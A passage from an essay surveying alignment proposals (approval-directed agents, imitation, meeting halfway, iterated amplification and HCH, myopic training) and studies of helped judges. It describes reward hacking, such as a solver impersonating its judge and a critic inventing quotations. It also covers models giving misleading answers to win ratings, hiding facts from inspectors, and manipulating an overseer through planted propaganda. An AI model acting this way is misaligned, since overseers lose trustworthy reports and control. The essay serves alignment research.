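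Another definition uses a judge who watches one attempt, equally likely to be the human's or the robot's, and guesses whose it was. If the robot always fails, the judge answers "human" after a fast success and "robot" after a collapse. He is wrong only when the attempt is the human's and it fails. Half the attempts are the human's and 5% of those fail, so he is right 97.5% of the time. If the robot stacks slowly instead, he is always right.

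| Robot's strategy | KL(robot‖human) | Judge's accuracy | Overseer's rating (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fail | about 3 nats | 97.5% | 0 |
| Always stack slowly | infinite | 100% | 0.9 |

The judge's verdict is less clear-cut than the divergence. He would be right 97.5% of the time against a robot that stacked slowly 95% of the time and failed the other 5%, the same as against one that always failed. But if he compares one attempt by the human with one by the robot, he is right about 99.9% of the time against the robot that usually stacks slowly and 97.5% of the time against the one that always fails.

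An overseer can see that a tower built slowly is nearly as good as one built quickly and that a collapsed pile is worthless. An approval-directed robot therefore stacks the blocks slowly, even though the human has never done so.

Christiano concludes that an imitator which can't match its demonstrator comes with no guarantee. The human's stack sometimes collapses too, but he fails ten times in a row only about once in ten trillion sets of ten attempts, while the robot that always fails does so every time. If ten collapses in a row were dangerous, the closest copy of the human would be dangerous. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed avoids this because its total divergence from the demonstrator grows more slowly than the number of steps, whereas the robot's grows by 3 nats with every attempt.

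To fix the robot, its designer has to let it leave the set of things the human does, and that set was the source of the guarantee. Slow stacking and the forged receipt look alike from this point of view. No demonstrator ever did either, so both have an infinite divergence, and only someone's opinion of the actions can separate them. (Developers use the same divergence as a penalty to keep chatbots near an imitation-trained starting point, as Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.)

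Christiano responds by falling back on maximization, which he calls the only response that people really understand. The robot can maximize at the level of outcomes, by inferring what the human wants and pursuing it, or at the level of actions, by seeking a high score from a rater.

Robots often can't copy their teachers. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study errors that no amount of data or computation can remove, because the learner can't behave as the expert does. A humanoid robot may be able to complete a backflip from the halfway point but not reach that point. Having a person demonstrate by controlling the robot remotely doesn't always solve this, because wear and manufacturing faults make two robots of the same model move differently.

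Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore look for the best behaviour the learner can carry out. They judge a behaviour by its outcomes, measuring how far it falls short of the expert's under the least favourable reward function in some set. Suppose the set for the blocks contains only a function that gives a reward of 1 for a standing tower. Constant failure falls short of the human by 0.95, and slow stacking beats the human by 0.05. If the designer adds a second function that gives a reward of 1 for a tower that stands within 5 seconds, both strategies fall short by 0.95 in the worst case. The demonstrations don't show how much speed matters, so somebody still has to decide.

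### Which protections carry over

An approval-directed agent keeps the protection against obvious harm, because an overseer who recognizes that an action is harmful gives it a low rating. This covers many of the catastrophes people worry about. If the agent consults Hugh as he is now, as Byrnes proposes, the protection also covers plans to deceive him.

Approval gives much weaker protection against harm that nobody recognizes. Suppose a web page that looks like a helpful delivery tracker steals customers' passwords, and nobody at the shop knows. The clerk has never sent anyone the link, so a good imitator almost certainly won't. But the manager might think sending the link is a nice touch and rate it 0.95. Imitation only requires that the demonstrator not do the harmful thing, while approval requires the overseer to notice that it is harmful.

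| Protection | Good imitator | Approval-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids harm that the human recognizes | Yes, if he avoids it himself | Yes, if he rates it low |
| Avoids harm that looks good to the human | Yes, unless he does it himself | No |
| Keeps to things people do | Yes | No |
| Doesn't search for the action that scores best | Yes | No |
| Doesn't learn new schemes that pay off only after several steps | Yes | Yes, with myopic training and ratings that don't depend on outcomes |
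| Avoids the human's careless mistakes | No | Yes, if he rates them low |

The fourth row describes the worry about maximization that Carey and Turner emphasized. The fifth row is the only one where approval can match imitation without relying on Hugh to spot the danger in each action, because the outcome there depends on how training assigns credit.

### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, Christiano proposes that the human do the task in a way the robot can copy, so that the robot can succeed while still imitating. If the human slows down and takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks, the robot can stack them slowly and still be doing what a human does.

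The proposal is a game between Hugh, Arthur and a second AI system, Eva, a classifier. In each round Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva tries to tell whose attempt is whose. Hugh must always accomplish the task, but otherwise he tries to pass for Arthur. Arthur only tries to pass for Hugh and doesn't need to know anything about the task. Christiano adapted the game from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples, such as pictures, and another tries to tell them from real ones. He added cooperation from Hugh, the source of the real examples.

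Eva gets 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur gets the opposite. When Hugh stacks quickly and fails 5% of the time, Arthur can expect −0.95 if it always fails and −1 if it stacks slowly, so it chooses to fail. When Hugh stacks slowly and always succeeds, Arthur gets −1 if its blocks collapse, because the collapse identifies it. If it stacks slowly, Eva has to guess at random and Arthur gets 0 on average, so it now stacks the blocks, but only because Hugh does.

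Playing a full round for every action would take too much of Hugh's time, so Arthur usually acts without one. Occasionally the system pauses before Arthur's action takes effect. Hugh, who hasn't seen the action, studies the situation, learns from Eva what would reveal an action as his, and produces his own. Eva then compares the two actions. Arthur assumes that each action will be checked this way and chooses the one that would do best.

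Arthur can learn this way only within what Christiano calls the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's. Suppose Eva sorts all the ways of achieving some task X into a set H, which it attributes to Hugh, and a set A, which it attributes to Arthur. The game gets stuck if Hugh can't learn to achieve X by any method in A and Arthur can't learn to do so by any method in H. The intersection can achieve X if Eva can't learn a sorting that makes the game get stuck.

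In the block-stacking example, Eva might put fast stacking in H and slow stacking in A, but Hugh can learn to stack slowly, so this sorting doesn't separate him from Arthur permanently. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Eva can separate them permanently. An agent limited to what both can do then couldn't move at all, although Hugh and Arthur each can.

Only Hugh tries to produce good results in the world. Eva's training rewards correct guesses and Arthur's rewards fooling Eva, and neither reward depends on what the action leads to. Any ingenuity about how to achieve X therefore comes from Hugh. Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Eva adds a further safeguard if it can recognize catastrophic actions. Hugh is very unlikely to take one, so Eva would classify it as probably Arthur's, and the system can refuse any action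 classified that way.

Arthur is still searching for actions that Eva will score well, though, and Eva can be wrong. The advantage over ordinary approval is that if Eva is competent, Arthur can expect no better score than a perfect copy of Hugh would get. Arthur could get a higher score by fooling a weak Eva, and Christiano notes that experiments with adversarial networks show that the two systems must be kept roughly equal in strength.

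Hugh's part may be the hardest, because he has to understand what distinguishes him from a machine and then find a way to do the task without it. In Christiano's video-game example, Eva learns that only the human ever collects stars, so Hugh stops collecting them and tries to score well by other means. For a harder task, Hugh would need Eva to explain herself or need to be able to inspect how she works, and he would probably need AI assistants as well.

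Later research supports the idea that a learner may need a demonstration it can follow more than the best one. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small language models tend to learn better from small teachers than from large ones. *SOD* (2026) tested a student model with 0.6 billion parameters under a standard method, in which the teacher guides text that the student has written. The student was less accurate with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. When the weight given to the teacher's guidance varied from step to step, the student did better with the larger teacher. Some robotics methods also automate Hugh's task of adapting the demonstration to the learner. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, describes one that gives more weight to demonstrations the learner could feasibly follow, and another that trains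 an intermediate policy in the learner's own environment to replace the expert.

These methods make copying easier, but they still limit the learner to what it and its teacher can both do. That may be much less than either Hugh or Arthur can do. Christiano would still have to build up Arthur's abilities in stages, as with approval-directed agents, and he was less certain that this would work for meeting halfway.

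## Training an assistant on a human who is helped by that assistant

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea of Arthur advising Hugh into a training method called iterated amplification. They intended it for tasks that no single person can demonstrate or judge, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A policy's results would provide some feedback, but only after years, which is far too slow for training.

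### How the rounds work

A person H receives a question and can put smaller questions to copies of the model M before answering. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls the person and the copies working together Amp(M). H in this role is an amplified overseer. M then trains on Amp(M)'s answers until it can give similar ones by itself. The improved copies help H answer the next questions slightly better, and M trains on those answers too. At the start M answers at random and can't help H, so it first learns to answer the questions H can answer alone.

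One test task uses a shuffled list of the numbers 1 to 64, in which each number points to a place in the list. The task is to find the place reached after following k pointers, for k up to 64. One simple approach is to split the k steps in half. Suppose H can follow only one pointer alone. M learns to do that in the first round. In the second, H asks M to follow one pointer and then another from there, and M learns to follow two. M can follow four after the third round and 64 after the seventh, although H never does anything harder than combine two answers.

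Christiano and colleagues trained models on five puzzles of this sort, with a hand-written program in place of H. The models learned them almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. A second model needed tens of thousands of examples to learn to imitate how H breaks up questions, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions. These puzzles break cleanly into smaller questions, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can break up interesting real problems.

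### Copying the answer or maximizing the rating

M can learn from the amplified overseer in two ways. In imitative amplification, it copies the answer H gives with its help. In approval-based amplification, H uses the help to rate M's answers, and M learns to give whichever answer he rates highest. If Mₙ is the model after n rounds, perfect training in the next round would give

imitative: Mₙ₊₁(Q) = Amp(Mₙ)(Q)

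approval-based: Mₙ₊₁(Q) = the answer X that maximizes Amp(Mₙ)("How good is X as an answer to Q?")

The 2018 experiments used copying, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need a reward for M to maximize. The approval-based version is Christiano's original design with an amplified overseer in Hugh's place. Training can still be myopic, because each answer earns a single rating. (A language model writes its answer word by word, so the training algorithm still has to spread the credit for that rating over the words.)

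Ratings are attractive because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) compares the move from demonstrating answers to rating them with the distinction in computer science between problems that are easy to solve and problems whose solutions are easy to check.

### Where each version ends up

If imitative amplification worked perfectly, M would answer exactly as H does with M's help. Each copy of M that H consults would then amount to another H, who consults further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this endless tree of people HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Reaching it would take unlimited data, training time and model size. Hubinger still thinks knowing the endpoint matters, because people can reason about the parts of the tree. All the ingenuity in it comes from humans, and whoever runs the training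 can choose them and tell them how to work.

One reader objected that human society is also a lot of humans, and it often does things that no intelligent person would decide on. Another pointed out that anybody can make HCH safe by telling everyone in it to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger granted this, and said he thinks HCH with careful people in the tree is more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI systems than to be dangerous.

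In approval-based amplification, each model maximizes the rating of a person who consults an earlier model, and that model learned to maximize the rating of a person who consulted a still earlier one. This forms a tree in which people alternate with rating-maximizers, and its output is generally neither HCH's answer nor the answer that HCH would rate most highly. Hubinger thinks a safety guarantee for this tree would be very hard to produce, because any of the models in it may be gaming its ratings.

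An invented two-level example shows how M can learn to give a misleading answer. The shop's manager is deciding whether to sell a new lamp. He has a laboratory report with a short summary and a 300-page appendix, and page 212 of the appendix records that one lamp in fifty overheated. In the first round, M learns to answer "Did any lamps overheat?" from the manager, who has no help yet and reads only the summary.

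| M's possible answer | Rating from the summary alone | Rating if he checks the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| "Not in the summary. I haven't checked the appendix." | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "Yes, one in fifty. See page 212." | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| "No, all fifty passed by a wide margin." | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the imitative version, M learns the first answer, because that is what the manager would write himself. In the second round, he considers whether to sell the lamp. He asks M about overheating, finds out that the appendix is still unread, and decides to wait, so M learns to say "wait".

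In the approval-based version, M learns to say, falsely, that all fifty lamps passed. In the second round, the manager rates answers to the larger question. He asks M about overheating, hears that all the lamps passed, and rates "sell it" 0.9 and "wait" 0.3, so M learns to say "sell it". His ratings were sensible given what he had heard, and "sell it" was not itself a trick. The misleading answer came from the first round, when M maximized the rating of someone who hadn't checked.

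If he had turned to page 212 in the first round, the second answer would have won and M would have warned him about the fault. The imitative version can also find the fault, but only if the manager thinks of a way to break up the question, such as having one copy of M read each page.

Hubinger also mentions a mixed scheme, in which imitation first produces an approximation of HCH and a separate model then learns to maximize the ratings that approximation gives. In the example, the manager would rate "sell it" and "wait" with help from the truthful copy of M, and would rate "wait" higher. The new model could still mislead him directly, but the copy of M helping him would not give him false information.

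*An overview of 11 proposals* pairs approval-based amplification with a safeguard in which the amplified overseer also estimates how likely M is to do something catastrophic, and training pushes that probability down. Hubinger worries that a model that gains by fooling H may also learn to hide facts from him during these inspections, or to obscure its own workings. But M has also learned to give H useful information, which could make him a better inspector.

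He is also undecided about how useful the resulting system would be. A rating-maximizer may produce ideas that no human would have had, or bad ideas that sound convincing. People will notice bad ideas that fail quickly, but if the ideas take a very long time to fail, the method could look much better than it is.

### Helped humans who search

William Saunders doubts that the two versions are so different. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019), he points out that H can use his helpers to run a search. H could generate many possible answers, have copies of M help him rate each one, and give the best. A perfect imitator of H would then give the highest-rated answer, just as a rating-maximizer would. In the lamp example, the falsehood gets into the imitative version if the manager picks his favorite of a thousand answers instead of writing his own.

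Wei Dai and Rohin Shah replied that this doesn't sound like imitation. If H searches only a little, for safety, an imitator should copy that limited search. Saunders answered that imitation allows unlimited search by default. Instructing people to search less might make the system much less capable, and somebody would first have to work out what kind of limited search is safe.

A longer search is more likely to find a false answer that the overseer rates highly. Suppose one possible answer in 10,000 is false but gets a higher rating than any true one. The chance of finding at least one such answer in n random tries is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 0.1% for ten tries and more than 99.99% for 100,000. Training on ratings is a very long search. Wei Dai worried that if the overseer has a weak spot, training will sooner or later try an answer that exploits it, and will then make that answer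 more likely. Saunders agreed, and thought imitation had the same problem. He hoped that the overseer could evaluate more carefully as the number of tries grew, or could reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one, but he admitted that nobody had yet shown that either would work.

Christiano also expects searches in both versions. He argued that searching many actions for the highest-scoring one is a good method, and that a system that can't use it safely won't be competitive. One reader answered that a search by the overseer is still likely to be safer than one by the training algorithm, since the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many candidates to try.

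In a later comment on Hubinger's argument, Saunders said that imitative amplification seemed safer to him where it can solve a problem without a search, and that he would use it as much as possible. He worried that many problems need the search, including finding better ways to break up questions than people use. He also thought restrictions could protect approval, such as having a sceptical judge quickly discard anything he didn't understand.

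### A model too weak to copy its overseer

Ought, a research organization, tested these ideas with human participants. In 2019 it switched from having people break up tasks to having them break up the evaluation of experts' work. Wei Dai, summarizing an email conversation with Christiano, Saunders and Hubinger, explained that Christiano and Ought had moved towards approval because each round makes the amplified overseer more capable, until M can't copy it. Imitation then gives M the wrong incentive, as it does for the robot that drops the blocks every time because that is the closest it can get to copying a human.

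Something similar could happen with the lamp report. Suppose the manager now has 300 helpers and always answers with an exact failure rate, while M is too weak to extract one from a long report. M's closest imitation of him would still give a failure rate, usually a wrong one, because he never says he doesn't know. If he instead scores M's answers, using his helpers to check them, he can give an invented failure rate a score of 0 and an honest "I can't tell" a score of 0.4.

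Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and back off whenever M stopped learning. This is close to Christiano's idea of meeting halfway, but Dai got no reply. He also reported that Saunders, and presumably Christiano, believed the approval-based version could be safe. Dai didn't understand their reasons well, and Saunders had yet to give him a fuller argument.

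### Rating an answer by its closeness to one's own

Hubinger notes that approval-based amplification could still lead to HCH if H rated M's answer by how close it was to his own. H would decide on his own answer before looking at M's. Hubinger doubts that this prevents gaming, because H still sees M's answer before rating it, and seeing it could change how he thinks about the rating.

How much the doubt matters depends on how well M can predict H. Suppose the manager rates closeness from 0 to 1. If M knows exactly what he has written, it scores 1 by repeating it, and manipulating him can't raise the score. But suppose he is equally likely to have written "wait" or "ask the manufacturer", and would rate either one 0.2 for closeness to the other. M's best honest guess then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 on average, while an answer that persuades him he had meant it all along might score 0.9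 in both cases. Closeness ratings are therefore hardest to game when M can copy H well, and in that case there was little reason to give up imitation.

If distance is a fixed measure computed without H, M can't improve its score by persuasion, but the problem of the robot that drops the blocks returns. In *Against mimicry* on Arbital, Christiano falls back on a rater who scores how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. This rater could count "I can't tell" as closer to the manager's answer than an invented failure rate, but to do so he would have to judge what matters in an answer. His score would then be a form of approval, and M could again try to sway him.

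Requiring closeness in the strict sense also means losing the warning about page 212. The manager would never have written it himself, although he could have recognized its value once he had turned to the page.

### Models trained on helped ratings

Two studies from 2026, described below, show how reliable ratings are when the rater has help. In both, a weaker language model judges in place of H, and a stronger model writes the answers and advises the judge as a critic.

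Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how accurately judges marked answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. They did not train any model on the marks. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with hearing only the answer's author defend it. The score gives equal weight to accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

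In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and after seeing the critic's opinion, the judge checked the answer far less often and treated that opinion as testimony. The manager who takes M's word about the appendix makes the same mistake. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

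Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did train a model on such ratings, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems from the ratings of a smaller Gemini judge, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers had the correct answers but did not use them in this training, so they could see when the ratings diverged from accuracy.

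When the judge worked alone, accuracy soon began to fall while ratings kept rising. The model began inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60% of the way through. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the other main condition, the same model also learned to play the critic. If the judge gave the solution a rating of r, the critic earned 1 − r. The judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones lasted much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6% for the judge alone. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

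This is good evidence that a model's own help can make its overseer's ratings harder to game, at least in mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong. It doesn't settle the choice between approval and imitation, since no model in the experiment learned to copy the answers the judge would give with help. The critic also differs from a helper in amplification, because it is rewarded for defeating the solution rather than for answering the judge's questions well.

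The critic also exploited the judge, much as Hubinger feared models in the lower levels of his tree would. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Instructing it to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it was rewarded for attacking them.

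Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to very short replies. The critic now routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, the judge's verdicts became more reliable and accuracy almost matched that of the stronger judge with a critic, although the solver's replies were full of capitals, bold type and accusations.

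## The novel written paragraph by paragraph

Myopic training keeps an agent from learning schemes that are rewarded only later, but it leaves the overseer to predict which actions will lead to good results. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) that these predictions reintroduce the long-term goal. An overseer who wants useful work has to rate each action by how much it contributes to some later result, so an agent that takes the highest-rated action pursues that result, even though it is trained to maximize only the next rating.

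Ngo also thinks the overseer's task is very hard. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, could learn from a simple rule that recorded who had won. Training it by approval would have required somebody to understand the advantages of its moves before it could play them, which Ngo thinks would have delayed it by years or decades. The overseer's task is easier in ordinary RL. If an agent sends an email and nobody can tell whether it was a good one, the overseer can give a reward of 0, wait for the reply and reward the agent then.

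### From a rating to a reward

Let M(s, a) be the approval that action a receives in state s. Ngo points out that any such function is the optimal Q-function of some reward function, namely

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is again over the actions available in the next state, s′, and counts as zero if the task is over. In words, the reward is whatever remains of a rating after subtracting the discounted rating of the best next action.

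The optimal Q-function for this reward has to satisfy

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)].

Putting M in place of Q* on the right-hand side gives

E[M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′) + γ max M(s′, a′)] = M(s, a).

The last two terms cancel, so M satisfies the equation. If γ is below 1 and the ratings are bounded, the equation has only one solution, so M is Q*. An agent that takes the action with the highest approval then behaves exactly like one that maximizes the discounted sum of R over the whole future.

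Suppose γ = 0.9 and the shop's manager rates ways to handle a complaint, this time from 0 to 10. Phoning the courier gets a 9 and leads to a state where the best action, a well-informed reply, gets a 10. A bare apology gets a 6 and closes the case.

| Action | Approval | Best rating available next | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the courier | 9 | 10 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Send the informed reply | 10 | none, case closed | 10 |
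| Send a bare apology | 6 | none, case closed | 6 |

The phone call has no immediate reward, so its rating of 9 comes entirely from the discounted value of the reply it makes possible. Ordinary RL on the equivalent rewards values the call at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the apology at 6, so it chooses the call, just as an agent trained myopically on the ratings would.

The two kinds of training do differ in how much the agent has to discover. It learns immediately from the manager's 9 that the call is worth making, but it learns nothing from the reward of 0 until it has also tried the informed reply. Rohin Shah, who defended myopic training in the discussion of Ngo's post, objected that converting approval into reward undoes credit assignment that the overseer has already done. Ngo agreed that myopic training would work better if the conversion were this trivial. He sees an advantage in ordinary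 RL only if the overseer can use later rewards to correct ratings that turned out to be wrong.

The equivalent reward also needn't amount to a dangerous goal, or even to a goal about results. One reader observed that the formula works for ratings drawn at random, and nobody would conclude that an agent acting on random ratings is seeking power. Suppose the manager gives an honest reply a 9 and a dishonest one a 1, though both close the case in exactly the same state. The rewards then differ by 8 only because he dislikes dishonesty. Ngo's conclusion therefore needs the further premise that ratings good enough to train a highly capable agent will in practice come from overseers predicting outcomes and judging how good they are.

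The equivalence also holds only if the agent can't influence its own training. If an agent can inflate the feedback at certain steps, ordinary RL teaches it to seek those steps out, while myopic training teaches it to exploit them only when it is already there. Ngo accepts this difference but gives it little weight, because he thinks that with basic precautions an agent is very unlikely to find a way to rewrite its training code by chance, so one that does tamper must already have been motivated to. Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting agents did find a way to tamper by chance, much more often under ordinary RL than under myopic approval, but they only had to push some blocks to do it.

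### Myopic training and myopic thinking

An agent that thinks myopically doesn't choose its actions for their long-term consequences. Ngo insists that this is different from having been trained myopically. An agent trained by ordinary RL on some reward and an agent trained myopically on the optimal Q-function of that reward both do well only if they can tell which actions have high Q-values. If planning far ahead helps the first agent find those actions, it helps the second just as much, so the second may well become a long-term planner too.

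Shah agreed, and didn't count myopic thinking among the main benefits of myopic training. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a later forum post, likewise says that myopic training might produce myopic thinking but doesn't guarantee it. It adds that nobody has yet defined myopic thinking precisely.

Hubinger cares much more about whether a model thinks myopically than whether its training is myopic. He hopes that a model that thinks myopically would have no reason to behave well during training in order to pursue other goals afterwards. His preferred candidate is a model that tries only to answer as HCH, an endless tree of people consulting people, would. Another participant asked him what in myopic training would favor a model that thinks "what would HCH do about this goal?" over one that simply adopts the goal. Hubinger cared about the difference because a true imitator also reproduces the odd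 habits of whatever it imitates, while a model that adopts the goal drops them. This explains how the two models would differ, but it gives little reason to expect training to produce the imitator.

### Predicting the rest of the book

In Ngo's main example, an agent has to write bestselling novels, but its designers let it submit only one paragraph at a time. They assume that a single paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone, so myopic training should give the agent no incentive to try. The agent plans an N-paragraph novel that is a good read and also contains a lot of pro-AI propaganda, then submits the first paragraph.

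The overseer judges the first paragraph by whether it leads to a good novel, so he predicts the other N − 1 paragraphs. If he predicts them accurately, he reads the propaganda in his own prediction and it influences him, even though the agent hasn't submitted any of it yet. He rates the first paragraph slightly higher as a result, and training strengthens the thinking that produced it, including the plan to manipulate him.

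Ngo argues that the overseer can't predict only that propaganda is coming, and not what it says, because the propaganda could be part of what would make the book a bestseller. The overseer can't rule this out without analysing the propaganda closely enough to know its effect on readers. The overseer also can't skip the manipulative passages, because the example assumes he doesn't know in advance what will manipulate him. If he did, he could withhold the reward under ordinary RL, and myopic training would add nothing.

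The overseer's predictions may be too vague to reproduce the propaganda, but Ngo argues that they are then also too vague to reward any plan that depends on equally fine detail. He imagines an agent building a rocket in a simulation. When the agent makes a particular kind of bolt, the overseer can rate that step highly only if he foresees that the rocket will need the bolt months later. Engineering generally tolerates less imprecision than persuasion does, since a slightly wrong bolt can ruin a rocket while slightly reworded propaganda probably still persuades. Predictions too vague to manipulate the overseer would therefore be too vague to train a capable agent. Ngo doesn't rule out a level of detail that is both safe and useful, but he thinks it unlikely.

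The rocket is a weaker example than it seems. An engineering manager can approve a bolt because it meets a specification, without picturing the launch, and can approve a bracket months later because it fits the bolt. Most details then affect the ratings only when they are needed. This works for designs that people know how to divide into parts, but not when a bolt's purpose makes sense only within a design that no person has thought of. People would most want a superhuman engineer for designs of that kind.

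Whether the propaganda reaches the overseer also depends on whose continuation he imagines. It reaches him if he predicts what this particular agent will write next, but not if he asks how well an honest novelist could continue from the same opening. In the second case, though, he may give a high rating to an opening that the agent is about to spoil.

Hubinger objected that the example doesn't apply to imitative amplification. In that method, the overseer writes his own paragraph, training measures how far the model's paragraph is from it, and nobody has to predict what the model's paragraph would lead to. Ngo called this a reasonable point but doubted that imitative amplification could compete with other methods.

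### Rating the first paragraph last

The overseer wouldn't need to predict the novel if he waited until it was finished. Shah suggested letting the agent complete a whole task and only then rating each action separately. Training remains myopic in the sense that each action is reinforced only by its own rating, but the overseer has seen the outcome. Ngo calls this semi-myopia.

Ngo grants that semi-myopia removes part of the handicap, since it is easier to judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction than from the draft. But it also restores the incentive that myopic training was supposed to remove. Suppose the first 200 paragraphs gradually persuade the overseer that paragraph 201 is a masterpiece. If he reads all 201 before rating any, he gives higher ratings to the 200 that led up to the last one, and training reinforces every one of them. Ordinary RL would do much the same after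 a single large reward for paragraph 201. Ngo argues that defenders of myopic training can't rely on hindsight to show that it is practical and still claim the safety benefits of training without hindsight.

Shah's comparison is different because he assumes that the overseer has the same information under both kinds of training. If the overseer may wait until the end of the task to give rewards, they may also wait to give approval. Shah agrees that anyone worried about manipulation over N steps shouldn't let the agent take N steps before evaluating them. Ngo concedes that for plans that take decades, waiting isn't practical in either case and somebody has to predict the outcome.

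### Berries and boats

Shah defends approval mostly by arguing that small errors in it are unlikely to make a catastrophe the agent's best strategy, whereas small errors in a reward function can. He accepts that perfect approval could be converted into perfect reward, but people will provide neither. Most simple reward functions give a capable agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Approval gives it those reasons only if the overseer thinks such steps are right.

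Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If it gets points for berries, it has a reason to acquire power, because power brings more berries. An overseer who approves of actions to the extent that he expects them to lead to more berries creates the same incentive, provided his expectations are correct. Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo pointed out that an overseer who noticed the attempt could also punish it with a negative reward.

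Shah's other example is a real failure, which OpenAI described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the computer game Coast Runners, the designers wanted an agent to finish a boat race as quickly as possible. DeepMind (2020) explains that the agent got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, so its best strategy was to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Shah argues that nobody watching would have approved of the turns that took the boat round again. He admits that a person assigning the rewards by hand might also have prevented the circling, but he claims that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

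Errors also spread differently. Suppose somebody mistakenly assigns a reward of 100 to a state 20 steps away. With γ = 0.9, ordinary RL can add as much as 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12, to the value of a step towards that state, which is more than the total value of phoning the courier. If the mistake is instead a rating of 100 for one action, myopic training reinforces that action but gives the agent no reason to travel 20 steps to reach it.

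Ngo thinks that counting the affected states in this way is misleading, because the mistake may lie in the overseer's judgement rather than in one number. If the overseer wrongly believes that the distant state is wonderful, he will raise his ratings for all 20 steps on the way there, and the error will spread through his foresight as thoroughly as it would have through training. Abram Demski similarly suggested in the discussion that independent errors in individual ratings would do little harm, but that one wrong conclusion about human values that affects a great many ratings could be as bad as an error in a reward.

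Alex Turner leaned towards Shah's side. He compared an agent rewarded when he has a fun day with one that seeks his approval for each action, where he approves if he thinks the action will lead to a fun adventure. He expects the first to take over the world, but thinks the second would do so only if a large number of nearly independent judgements all favored steps that add up to a takeover. Ngo denied that the judgements are independent, because Turner would be answering the same question about the same future each time. Turner's approval therefore protects against a takeover only to the extent that he would object to some of the steps in themselves, as the manager objects to a forged receipt.

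Shah summed up their main disagreement as whether people can give approval in any way other than by estimating how good an action's consequences are, and Ngo broadly agreed. Ngo had in mind agents that find new strategies, and he argued that it is much easier to reward the success of such a strategy than to see the merit of its first step. Shah expects the overseer to have help from amplification or debate, and so to be more capable than the agent in training. The agent could then be superhuman and original without ever outrunning its overseer. He conceded that if the agent is the more intelligent of the two, the overseer would probably have to focus on consequences. Ngo replied that he too had mostly been considering a more intelligent overseer, and that the answer would depend on what really goes on during amplification. (Farquhar and colleagues, with Shah as senior author, later tested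 step-by-step approval in experiments.)

### What people's ratings measure

Shah thinks people can often rate actions without working out their consequences. Most people reject killing one person to save five others with his organs, and Shah doubts that they reach this judgment by comparing outcomes. He thinks people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when something is new. Ngo thinks people judge actions by their outcomes by default. Studies of how people train simple learners give each view some support.

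In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering a garden. After each step, the trainers could respond with anything from an electric shock (scored as −1) to treats (+1). The researchers wanted to know whether these responses would work as rewards for a learner that maximizes its total reward.

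A dog that walked up the path, turned back through the garden and returned to its starting point collected an average of +1.20 per circuit, because the praise on the path outweighed the punishment in the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 trainers. A dog that maximizes its total reward would keep going round, like the boat. A dog that treats each response as a comment on the step it has just taken has no reason to repeat the circuit, and neither does one with γ = 0.

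In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a longer report published in 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues had 180 people train dogs that actually learned from the responses. Some dogs maximized total reward, and others tried to infer which behavior the trainer wanted. By the end, all the groups were about equally good at staying on the path, but only the dogs that tried to infer the trainer's wishes reliably went into the house. The others lingered on the path to collect more praise. Their trainers didn't cut back the praise any more than the other trainers did, even though they had been promised a bonus that depended on the dog's performance.

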